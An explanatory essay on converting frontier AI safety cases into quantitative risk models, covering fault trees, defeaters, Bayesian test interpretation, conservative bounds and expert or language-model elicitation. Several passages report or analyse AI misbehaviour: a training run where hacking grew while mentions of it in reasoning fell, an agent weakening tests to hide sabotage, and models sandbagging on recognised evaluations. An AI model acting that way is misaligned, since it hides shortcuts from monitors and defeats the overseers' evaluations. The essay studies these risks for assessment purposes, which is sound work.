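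Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

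If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Those it did mention fell only from about 89 to about 80, a much smaller drop than 61%. Anyone counting hacking-related words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half while it was growing.

Taking a shortcut leads the model to mention it, so mentions are normally a useful signal. But the penalty acted on the mentions directly and left the reason for taking shortcuts in place. In a comparable run, Google had removed the reasoning from view and mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. An assessor who had copied the argument's arrow, from mentions to shortcuts, would have expected the penalty to reduce both.

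Mentions can still be part of the pathway if a monitor uses them to detect shortcuts. The pathway would then run from the model taking a shortcut to the monitor failing to notice it. A monitor that relied entirely on mentions could have caught at most 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start of this run and at most 63.6% at the end.

Some substitutions are too vague to translate. RobotCorp's first safety case inherited Google DeepMind's assumption that oversight designed for human employees works equally well on an AI. Barrett and colleagues replaced this assumption because no measurement could count for or against it. Their new claim is that review catches at least a stated share of the harmful changes that testers plant. An assessor can negate this claim to get a usable event, in which a harmful change gets through review.

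### Evidence and side-claims

When a claim rests directly on evidence, the event comes from the claim, and the evidence helps to estimate the event's probability. In the cyber example, the developer cites a successful test of its emergency protocol to show that it would take the system offline within a day. The event in the pathway is the developer taking longer than a day in a real emergency. The test is not part of the pathway because passing it doesn't itself take the system offline in an emergency.

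An exception occurs when the process that produces the evidence also acts as a safeguard. RobotCorp runs automated tests on new code, and the results both support the safety case and determine whether the code can enter the product. If the agent writes some of those tests, it could write one that fails to detect the agent's own sabotage. "The agent weakens a test" is then an event on the pathway. Barrett and colleagues conclude more generally that attacks on the systems that produce safety evidence can be a risk pathway.

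Side-claims need more individual treatment because their roles vary between arguments. "We have identified all the hazards" is a claim of completeness. Its negation, that some hazard is missing, is a reason to search for another pathway rather than an event. The side-claim in the seven-day example is about time, and its negation becomes the delays in the sum. A side-claim that a test was representative affects only how far the assessor should trust the result. A side-claim that two safeguards are independent affects how the model combines their failures, since a shared cause could defeat both.

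A side-claim can contain a safeguard. RobotCorp's claim about code review applies to a specified version of the agent with specified tools and permissions. After any update, the agent may propose changes but can't merge them into the product until RobotCorp has repeated its evaluation. An assessor who treated this as background information would miss a possible failure in which an updated agent gets its merging rights back too early.

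### Which defeaters become events

Some defeaters describe something that goes wrong in the world, and these belong on a pathway. Others only weaken the reasons for believing a claim, and these should instead widen the range of values the assessor considers plausible.

Whether a defeater is rebutting or undercutting doesn't determine whether it belongs on a pathway. For example, one defeater in *Assessing confidence* is that the developer may not follow the emergency protocol under pressure. In the argument, this casts doubt on the evidence by challenging the side-claim that the test was representative. But it also describes executives leaving a dangerous system running because switching it off would be expensive, which could happen even if nobody had run a test.

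A more reliable method is to suppose that the defeater is true and ask what changes. The defeater describes an event if the harm becomes more likely because people or systems behave differently, but not if the only change is in what the assessor should believe. The table applies this test to six defeaters from the cyber template, as *Assessing confidence* summarises them.

| Defeater | Event for the pathway | Effect on uncertainty |
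|---|---|---|
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | Monitoring detects an attack late or never | None directly |
| Developers have an incentive not to shut a system down | The developer delays or refuses | None directly |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | A victim hides an attack, so monitoring doesn't find it | Past losses may be higher than the records show |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | None | The model may be more capable than it looks |
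| Aggregated scores may miss real capabilities | None | The model may be more capable than it looks |
| Attackers' own datasets may undermine the evaluation | Criminals train the model further on their own data | Results for the original model are a weaker guide |

Two of the six belong in both columns, so the assessor should split each into an event and a doubt and record both. The estimate would miss a way for the harm to happen if the event were left out, and would look more precise than it is without the doubt.

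The assessor can widen the range more in one direction than the other. If evaluators were under pressure to show that a model was safe, they would be more likely to understate its abilities than to exaggerate them, so the assessor should extend the range mainly towards greater capability, and perhaps move the best guess that way too.

### Converting a whole diagram by rule

Software that could convert an entire safety case diagram automatically would save a lot of work. The simplest rule for turning a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation into a fault tree would be to negate every goal and join the negated sub-goals under each parent with OR. This would preserve the hierarchy and let a reader trace every event in the tree back to a goal.

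The conversion would also repeat most of the mistakes described above. The tree would join RobotCorp's successive safeguards with OR instead of AND, and would treat the seven-day limit as failed whenever the developer missed any of the three deadlines. A substitution would put a test result on the path to the harm. Assumptions in the diagram, such as "all credible hazards have been identified", would be left out because they aren't goals. A person can correct all this, but only by reading the claims, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

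*Assessing confidence* presents a different kind of rule, taken from Assurance 2.0, for safety cases in Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. Each kind of argument step has a formula for calculating confidence in a higher claim from confidence in the claims below it. These rules preserve the support structure and the side-claims, which is an advantage over the simple fault tree. However, they cannot represent alternative safeguards or give one sub-claim more weight than another.

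A Bayesian network can restore some of what these formulas lose. In the simplest version, each claim is a true-or-false variable whose probability depends on the claims beneath it. *Assessing confidence* points out that such networks can give sub-claims different weights and handle more complicated relationships than "all of these must be true". One option is a "noisy-OR", in which each cause has only some chance of producing the effect. However, someone has to supply more inputs than the formulas need.

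Even a very good network of this sort calculates only the probability that the top-level claim is true. It doesn't calculate how many attacks will succeed each year or what they will cost, because its arrows still follow the argument. To get those numbers, the assessor has to replace the claims with events and quantities and redraw the arrows in causal order. The assessor can easily tell the two kinds of network apart by the final result, which is probably a measure of confidence if it has no unit, such as dollars per year, and no event attached to it.

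### Finding the pathways that are missing

Even a careful translation of a safety case contains only what the safety case's writers thought of. The assessor therefore begins the last step of the procedure by asking how the harm could happen if every claim in the safety case were true.

In the seven-day example, harm could occur in three ways that don't contradict any sub-claim of C2.2.1. An attack could do most of its damage within hours. Criminals could be running a stolen copy of the model that the developer cannot switch off. If hospitals had come to depend on the system, the shutdown itself could cause harm, and a false alarm would be enough to trigger it.

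Wisakanto and colleagues recommend analysing pathways in both directions. The assessor works forwards from something the system can do to where it could lead, and backwards from a harm to what could have produced it. An assessor working backwards from extortion will quickly think of criminals who get in with a stolen password, which someone who started from the filter might never consider.

Comparing the pathways with knowledge of a similar danger from another field can also reveal gaps. A scheming AI agent somewhat resembles a disloyal employee, so Barrett and colleagues checked their RobotCorp safety case against guidance on insider risk from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. The safety case had left out the possibility of the agent influencing employees or helping an outsider get into the company's systems, and it contained little about leaks of commercial secrets. They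 concluded that an insider threat can be a collaboration between an AI and a person, who may not realise they are taking part.

Some pathways are missing because the writers left them to another document. RobotCorp's safety case develops the branch on scheming but leaves human malice and honest mistakes to separate safety cases. Those two branches account for three-quarters of the risk permitted in its budget.

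## Finding the right probability for each step

Once the events are in causal order, each needs a probability or a rate. Suppose the developer of the coding assistant writes, "We are 99% confident that the filter lets through at most 0.1% of extortion-related requests." The chance that a criminal's next request gets through could still be more than 1%. An assessor would be wrong to enter 0.1%, 1%, or the product of the two for that chance.

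### The chance of harm and confidence in the claim

The 0.1% describes the filter, and the 99% describes the developer's knowledge of it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) makes the same distinction between uncertainty in the world and uncertainty in our beliefs about it. The two numbers can change separately. Another month of testing might raise the 99% without changing the filter, while an update might lower the 0.1% but leave the developer less sure of it.

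*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains the difference with a weather forecaster who expects sun all day tomorrow. If records show that such forecasts are wrong 1 time in 20, the forecaster can add that they are 95% confident. The 95% comes from the forecasting track record and isn't part of the forecast. A closer analogy would be a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain. They could be 95% confident that 10% is about right, and rain the next day would not prove them wrong. Similarly, one missed request doesn't show that the filter misses more than 0.1% of them.

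A developer can trade the strength of a claim against the confidence it deserves. The same evidence justifies more confidence in "The chance of more than $1 billion in damage is at most 2%" than in "The system poses no cyber risk", which is so strong that it deserves little confidence. A safety case with 99% confidence in its top-level claim may therefore describe a more dangerous system than a safety case with 80% confidence in a stronger claim.

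Low confidence also tends to raise the estimate. The chance that the next request gets through is the average of the filter's possible failure probabilities, weighted by how plausible each one is. When the most likely value is small, this average is usually higher, because the true value can't be below zero but could be many times higher than expected. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculated the effect for a safety system whose most likely failure probability was 0.003. The average was 0.004 with a narrow spread of plausible values and 0.01 with a wide spread.

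They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a European nuclear research project. Three doubted the system so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that its failure probability was below 0.01, but their remaining 10% of doubt raised the average implied by their answers to about 0.01.

### Reading a test result in the right direction

The confidence an assessor needs is P(claim | evidence), the probability that a claim is true given a test result. Assessors can easily confuse this with P(evidence | claim), the probability of getting that result if the claim is true.

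Suppose the claim is that a model can't write working ransomware, and the evidence is that it failed a task that required this. (In a test of dangerous abilities, failure is the reassuring result.) The assessor starts out 70% confident that the model lacks the ability. A model without the ability would fail 99% of the time. A model with it would still fail 30% of the time, perhaps because the testers gave it poor tools. In 1,000 such cases, the results would be:

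| | Fails the test | Passes the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to write ransomware | 693 | 7 | 700 |
| Able to write ransomware | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 783 | 217 | 1,000 |

Of the 783 models that fail, 693 lack the ability. The assessor's confidence should therefore rise from 70% to 88.5%, not to 99%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(unable | fails) = (0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.885

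The 30% affects the answer much more than the 99% does. Raising the 99% to 100% would increase the answer only to 88.6%, whereas cutting the 30% to 5% would increase it to 97.9%. It is therefore worth asking the developer how often a model that has the ability would fail the test. One way to find out is to give the test to a model that has already written working ransomware in other tests.

The starting figure of 70% matters too. A developer who was 88% confident before the test and 88.5% confident afterwards would report the same final figure, but the test would have contributed almost nothing. Following Bloomfield and Rushby, *Assessing confidence* therefore measures the weight of evidence by how much it changes the assessor's confidence. One measure subtracts the earlier confidence from the later one, giving 0.185 in the ransomware example and 0.005 for the developer who started at 88%.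 Another takes the logarithm of their ratio.

New evidence helps most when it differs from what the assessor already has. A second failed test with the same error rates raises confidence from 88.5% to 96.2% if the two tests' errors are unrelated, but leaves it at 88.5% if the tests are so similar that a model that fails one always fails the other.

### When a model recognises the test

These calculations assume that a model with the ability tries to succeed. But a model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose. Able models would then fail more often, so a failure would be weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability.

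Suppose there is a 40% chance that an able model would recognise such tests and hide its ability, and that otherwise it would still fail 30% of the time. An able model would then fail with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 58%, and after a failed test the assessor's confidence that the model lacks the ability would be 79.9% instead of 88.5%. If an able model were certain to hide its ability, the test would be useless, and a failure would slightly lower the assessor's confidence, to 69.8%, because models without the ability occasionally pass by luck.

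Running more tests hardly helps if a model may be hiding an ability, because a model that hides it in every test produces the same failures as a model that lacks it. If a model failed ten tests whose errors were unrelated, and there were no chance that it was hiding the ability, the assessor could be more than 99.999% confident that it lacked the ability. With a 40% chance that an able model would hide the ability in all ten tests, confidence would reach only 84%.

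If the model recognises a test but tries just as hard, the evidence is no weaker, so the assessor needs to know whether recognition changes the result. The developer could check this by comparing the model's scores on obvious tests with its scores on tasks copied from ordinary use. Tests of good behaviour have the same weakness, since a badly behaved model might behave well when it suspects somebody is watching.

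### Matching the unit

A probability from a safety case may be correct but apply to the wrong unit. Suppose that an attempt at extortion using the coding assistant has a 0.1% chance of success, and that criminals make 500 attempts a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The same 0.1% gives very different annual figures for different numbers of attempts.

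| Attempts per year | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

The right column depends on the question. Expected successes are right for estimating annual cost, because five successful attacks cost about five times as much as one. The last column is right for checking a limit such as "no more than a 1% chance of any successful attack this year". The two values are almost equal when both are small, so the difference is easy to forget until the number of attempts grows.

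The chance of at least one success depends on whether the attempts are independent. The 0.1% might mean that each attempt has its own small chance of success, or that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the assistant has some flaw that makes every attempt succeed. Both interpretations give 0.5 expected successes a year. But the chance of at least one success is 39% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, where the flaw would make all 500 attempts succeed. In the second case, the 0.1% expresses uncertainty about a single fact, so an assessor who compounds it over 500 attempts is wrongly treating them as independent.

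### What a clean test record can show

Developers often report that a safeguard passed every test. If a filter misses a share p of dangerous requests, the chance that it blocks n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 4,602, this is about 1%. Bishop and colleagues therefore say that 4,602 successes without a failure support a failure probability below 0.001 with 99% confidence. For 95% confidence, the upper bound is about 3/n, so 300 tests without a failure support a failure probability below about 1%.

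This argument also moves from P(evidence | claim) to P(claim | evidence), so it needs a prior. The 99% is correct if the assessor initially considered every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. An assessor who initially had good reason to think the filter was poor would end up less confident.

The calculation also assumes that each case was as likely to come up in testing as in real use, and that the testers noticed every failure. A developer can come close to meeting the first assumption for equipment that responds to a known mix of faults. This is much harder for a filter that faces criminals, because they look for requests that get through and then repeat them. A filter could block 4,602 typical requests and still miss almost every request from a forum whose members have found its weakness. The second assumption is easier to correct for. If the testers noticed only half of the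 failures, a test with no recorded failures would support a failure probability below 0.002 instead of 0.001.

Demonstrating a very low probability requires an impractical amount of testing. Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* cites a calculation for self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND. To show with 95% confidence that they kill no more than about one person per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

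Strigini suggests two ways to get more from a limited driving record. The first is to include what the engineers knew before the driving began. If they were already 90% confident that the cars met a stricter target, the cars would need only about a quarter of the mileage RAND calculated, but with 10% prior confidence the cars would need more. The second is to make a claim about a shorter period. After 6.5 million miles without a death, even 10% prior confidence that the cars are much safer than required can support 99.9% confidence in no deaths over the next 65,000 miles. An AI developer could use the same approach to justify another month of deployment, then reconsider.

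All of this assumes that neither the system nor its surroundings change, which, as Strigini points out, isn't true of cars that get software updates. A change in surroundings can even raise the estimated risk despite a clean record. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) gives an example with five driving conditions. The most dangerous was expected to make up about 10% of driving but made up 25% of the 500 miles observed. There were no accidents, so the estimated risk for each condition fell. But on Popov's inputs, the overall estimate rises from about 0.23% to 0.25% per mile, because more of the driving turned out to be dangerous. A count of total miles and total accidents would not reveal this. For the coding assistant, the assessor should similarly ask which kinds of customer produced the clean record and whether the mix is changing.

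### Turning two numbers into one

Often the assessor has only a summary, such as 99% confidence that the filter's failure probability is at most 0.001. Bloomfield and colleagues showed how to convert this into a single number that is safe to use, and Bishop and colleagues later extended the calculation.

Call the claimed limit x and the doubt y, so that the developer has confidence 1 − y that the failure probability is at most x. The assessor knows nothing else and assumes the worst in both cases. If the claim is true, the worst possible failure probability is x. If it is false, the worst is 1, meaning that the filter fails every time. The expected failure probability is then at most:

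(1 − y) × x + y × 1 = x + y − xy

For x = 0.001 and y = 0.01, this is 0.001 + 0.01 − 0.00001, or 0.01099, almost all of which comes from the doubt, y. If the developer's 99% is justified, the assessor can enter 1.1% for the chance that the next request gets through and be sure that it isn't too low.

Engineers have sometimes handled this doubt less formally. When British experts assessed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, they couldn't agree that the software in its main protection system would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recall that the assessors seemed at one stage to reason that, because they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure. By the formula, this works only if they were at least 99.91% confident in the stronger claim, which is probably more than "reasonably confident" meant.

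The bound is so high because it assumes that failure is certain if the claim is false. A few successes are enough to rule that out. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert starts with 99% confidence in a failure probability below 0.0005. The bound is 0.0105 before any tests, 0.00057 after 50 tests without a failure, and 0.000504 after 1,000. More tests can never bring it below 0.0005, because the expert hasn't said how probable lower values are. Popov warns that this kind of inference is not always conservative when driving conditions vary, though in his example it was only slightly too optimistic. After just one or two accidents, it became far too pessimistic to be useful.

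An assessor could instead argue that the claim can't be wrong by more than, say, a factor of 100. The worst case for the filter would then be a failure probability of 0.1, and the bound would fall from 1.1% to about 0.2%. Bloomfield and colleagues allow this but think it is harder to defend. Getting the test data is better. If the developer's 99% confidence came from 4,602 tests without a failure, and the assessor started by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely, the expected failure probability is about 1 in 4,600, or 0.02%. The 1.1% bound is fifty times higher because the two-number summary left out most of what the tests showed.

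Bishop and colleagues also warn against using the bound to calculate the chance of surviving many demands. For 500 requests, treating 1.099% as an independent chance of failure on each one would give a 99.6% chance that at least one gets through. The worst-case assumptions behind the bound are a 1% chance that the filter always fails and a 99% chance that it misses 0.1% of requests. If it misses 0.1%, it has a 61% chance of blocking all 500, so the correct chance that at least one gets through is about 40%.

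### When the argument itself is wrong

A developer can be confident in a claim only because of an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the harm and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

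P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that, if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

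The effect of doubts about an argument depends on how low the reported risk is. Doubts might raise a 10% estimate negligibly, to 10.001%, and could equally well lower it. But when an argument gives a risk of one in a billion, almost any other answer is higher, so doubt pushes the estimate up.

Past mistakes give a rough estimate of P(not A). Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. To examine a particular argument, Ord and colleagues divide it into its theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The model for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear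 test left out a reaction, so it predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The chance of an error also depends on the length of the argument. A safety analysis for an American particle collider put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. Two researchers did find and fix a gap in the argument, but only after the collider had been running for five years.

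P(X | not A) is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues say that for the Large Hadron Collider "we really have very little idea" what value to give it. The right value may differ from the risk the assessor would have assumed without ever seeing the argument, because learning that the argument failed is itself evidence, and what it implies depends on how the argument failed. The risk may hardly change if the developer of an AI model copied one test score wrongly, but it could be far higher than anyone had assumed if the model had been hiding its abilities.

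Suppose a safety case puts the annual chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at one in a million, and the assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that its argument is seriously flawed.

| Chance of the attack if the argument is flawed | Overall chance per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 3 in a million |
| 1 in 200 | About 100 in a million |
| 1 in 20 | About 1,000 in a million |

The answer varies by a factor of more than 300, and the developer's figure of one in a million has almost no effect on the last two rows. Choosing one row would hide this, so the assessor should report the range.

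Another option is to work backwards from an acceptable level of risk. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. Since the disasters would kill everyone on Earth, their probability would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The assessor can then check whether anyone has given a reason to believe the chance is that low, which is easier than estimating it from scratch. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would also help, because both would have to fail.

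Setting P(X | not A) to 1 in this identity gives the same formula as the conservative bound, x + y − xy, with y as the chance of a flaw. But a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the chance of a flaw is often higher than the chance that the claim is false. An assessor who has already used one of these figures to allow for mistakes in the argument shouldn't add the other.

### Asking experts for a number

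Many claims come with no usable number. A safety case might say that "novices would struggle to adapt the code" when no experiment has measured how often they would fail. The assessor then has to ask experts to estimate the probability, preferably in a way that limits overconfidence and stops the most outspoken one from deciding the answer.

Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first studies the question and makes an estimate alone. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and each make a second estimate, and the assessor combines these second estimates. IDEA is a modified form of the Delphi method, developed at RAND in the 1950s, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's reasons between rounds.

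For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The question has to specify what has already happened. "How likely is a novice to adapt the code?" leaves it unclear whether the novice already has working code, and two experts who assume different answers will seem to disagree about the novice. Murray and colleagues also tie the question to a measured ability. For example, they ask how likely a crime group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a given benchmark task were the hardest that its AI model could reliably solve. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty so they can update the estimate when a better model arrives.

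The resulting three-point estimate contains more information than a best guess. Suppose an expert thinks a criminal would make 5 attempts a year, with 2 and 20 as absolute limits. For quantities like this, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, whose average is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. Here the average is (2 + 4 × 5 + 20) / 6, or 7 attempts. An assessor who used only the best guess would underestimate the expected number by 2.

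Murray and colleagues falsified 3 of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons for them, to test whether an expert reviewer would notice. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and noticing a planted error is easier than producing a correct estimate. They also admit that their ranges describe uncertainty about an average and not the full variety of possible outcomes, so the ranges probably underestimate risks dominated by a few enormous losses. The process is also slow, since one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

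If the experts can't support a precise figure, they can choose a band that covers an order of magnitude, as Wisakanto and colleagues do. "Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000" is an honest answer to many questions about AI. If the assessor needs a single value, the geometric midpoint of that band, about 1 in 316, is a reasonable choice because it is the same factor away from both ends. Bands become less useful in long pathways because multiplying them widens the range. With three steps, the range already covers a factor of 1,000.

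### Asking language models instead

Few experts understand both AI and, say, ransomware. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes human domain experts as the most valid source of estimates but a scarce one, and suggests professional forecasters and language models as possible substitutes.

*Assessing confidence* describes an early version of a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models. The panel used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each assigned one of 40 professional roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event, then received a summary of the panel's answers and estimated it again. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers was below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final estimate was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little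 between rounds.

The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All appeared after December 1, 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the data couldn't have included the answers. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters and was better calibrated, meaning that events it rated 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time, even though the human forecasts were sometimes more than six months newer. The panel tended to be wrong on questions where its members disagreed more, although with a p-value of 0.053 this may have been chance.

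Good calibration is not enough for a risk model. If the answer to 40% of the questions were yes, a panel that said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. This is a concern for the panel's next task, in which the researchers asked it how likely eight defeaters in the cyber safety case were to hold. Seven of its answers were between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, for the possibility of a model scheming to get around its fine-tuning, was 19%. The answers varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points over ten repeated runs, but copies of one model can consistently make the same mistake.

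These percentages also measure confidence that a doubt is justified, not failure rates. A developer can use the panel's 71% for "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" to decide which doubts to investigate first, but it can't be used as a probability in an event tree.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later asked more precise questions. They had panels of five simulated experts predict how well AI agents would score on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hiding one score at a time and showing the panel the rest. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points. When they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions became much worse, and on two of the benchmarks the correlation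 was negative. The panels were evidently using what they knew about the agents.

This is strong evidence that language models can fill a gap in a table of similar measurements, but risk models usually require estimates further from the data, such as the chance that a gang using one of these agents gets into a hospital's network. Even within the benchmarks, the largest error on one of them came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, as a new frontier model often is. The panels' plausible ranges were also too narrow, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

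Comparisons with human experts are less conclusive because nobody knows the right answers. Lorenz and Fritz repeated three human studies, two on cyber risk and one on sea-level rise, and found agreement on most quantities. The largest differences were in distant projections and open-ended counts. They traced one persistent difference, in a ransomware study, to a question whose assumptions were unclear. When they reworded the question, the estimates became consistent.

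*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found a similar pattern with nine human cyber experts. Simulated experts gave nearly the same probabilities as the humans, but significantly lower estimates of how much AI would increase quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. They therefore predicted less total risk. They also expressed less uncertainty. The humans disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, so their quantity estimates may not be a reliable standard.

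The lower estimates may be right. In a comparison by Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts reasonably doubted that a model that had mastered a benchmark of hacking puzzles would be as useful in real attacks. Still, an assessor who wants to avoid underestimating risk shouldn't rely on language models alone for the number of attackers or the size of losses. Language models are better suited to estimating the many step probabilities that would otherwise get no careful estimate, and to finding ambiguous questions before human experts spend time on them. Before using a panel's ranges, the assessor can ask the panel to estimate related figures that are already on record, count how often its ranges include the recorded values, and widen its other ranges accordingly.

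## Calculating confidence in a claim from the claims beneath it

A risk model sometimes needs the probability of a claim that nobody has tested directly. Suppose an assessor is estimating the annual losses from novel cyberattacks that use an AI system. The model branches on whether the developer takes the system offline within seven days of an attack. The probability that it does depends on C2.2.1, the seven-day claim, which has three claims with shorter deadlines beneath it. The evidence bears on those lower claims and covers monitoring, the procedure for updating the safety case, and a test of the emergency protocol. The assessor therefore has to calculate confidence in C2.2.1 from confidence in the claims beneath it.

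If the developer has records of how long each activity takes, the assessor will learn more by simulating the total time than by calculating confidence. The calculation is for safety cases with only degrees of confidence in true-or-false claims.

### Multiplying confidence or adding doubts

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby proposed two rules. Both assume that the sub-claims entail the parent claim, so the parent is at least as probable as all the sub-claims being true together. The product method multiplies the confidence values, c. The sum-of-doubts method works with doubts, where each doubt d is 1 − c:

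product: confidence in the parent = c₁ × c₂ × c₃

sum of doubts: confidence in the parent ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

If the second formula gives a negative number, the assessor uses zero.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses illustrative values of 0.6 for detection within one day, 0.9 for the update within five days and 0.8 for shutdown within one day. Multiplying these gives a confidence of 0.432. The doubts are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of at least 0.3.

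An example with ten equally likely possibilities shows how the two results relate. The detection claim is false in four of them, the update claim in one and the shutdown claim in two. If no two claims are false in the same possibility, all the claims are true in three possibilities, which gives a probability of 0.3. If the update and shutdown claims are false only where the detection claim is also false, all the claims are true in six, which gives 0.6. Assuming independence gives 0.432, which is between the two.

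The sum-of-doubts bound holds however the claims are related, although *Assessing confidence* mistakenly states that it assumes they are independent. The bound is exact when the doubts are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can be justified at once. If two doubts of 10% are independent, the chance that at least one is justified is 19%, not 20%, because both are justified in 1% of cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, identify the bound as the standard Fréchet lower bound and say it makes no assumptions about dependence.

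The mistake matters because claims in a safety case are rarely independent. *Assessing confidence* points out that the same team and budget might support all three activities in the example. An assessor who believed that the bound required independence would discard it in the cases where it is most useful.

### What side-claims do to the result

The figures above leave out the side-claims, such as the claim that the emergency test was representative. With these included, Bloomfield and Rushby report values of 0.48 for detection, 0.81 for the update and 0.56 for shutdown. Dividing these by the earlier figures gives 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 for the side-claims.

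With side-claims included, the product method gives about 0.2 for C2.2.1. The sum-of-doubts method gives zero, because the doubts about the three sub-claims and their side-claims add up to 1.3, even before counting the seventh component, the side-claim that the activities follow one another without delay.

*Assessing confidence* then works backwards from a target of 95% confidence in C2.2.1. If all seven components deserve the same confidence p, the two methods require:

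sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

Each component therefore needs about 99.3% confidence. Both methods in effect divide 5% of doubt among seven components, and their answers are close because small doubts rarely coincide, so adding them is nearly the same as multiplying the confidence values. If a full safety case had 100 components, each would need about 99.95%. It is hard to imagine anyone being that confident in a claim about how executives will behave in an emergency.

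Bloomfield and Rushby later defended using the product in this example. The second deadline starts when somebody detects the attack, so they read its confidence value as conditional on detection having happened on time, and the third value in a similar way. Conditional probabilities can be multiplied without assuming independence, so on this reading the product is exactly the probability that all three sub-claims are true. It is still only a minimum for the probability of the seven-day claim.

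However, they no longer recommend either method for general use. Both always produce very low confidence in the top-level claim of a large argument, and both largely ignore how the argument works.

### Why low confidence isn't a high chance of harm

A bound of zero on confidence in a safety claim means only that these inputs don't guarantee any confidence, not that the system is certain to cause harm. With the same inputs, the probability that all the sub-claims are true could be as high as 0.6 if the doubts about them overlap enough.

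Even if a claim is certainly false, harm may not follow. A developer could take nine days instead of seven, for example, and avoid harm by luck. To estimate risk from confidence in a claim, the assessor also needs the probability of harm if the claim is true and the probability of harm if it is false. The assessor then weights these by how likely the claim is to be true or false, as in the calculation for a flawed argument.

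Suppose the annual chance of a billion-dollar attack is 1% if the seven-day claim is true and 3% if it is false. With a confidence of 0.2 in the claim, the overall chance is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 3%, or 2.6%. With zero confidence, it is 3%. An 80% chance that the claim is false does not mean an 80% chance of an attack. Most of the effort goes into estimating the 3%.

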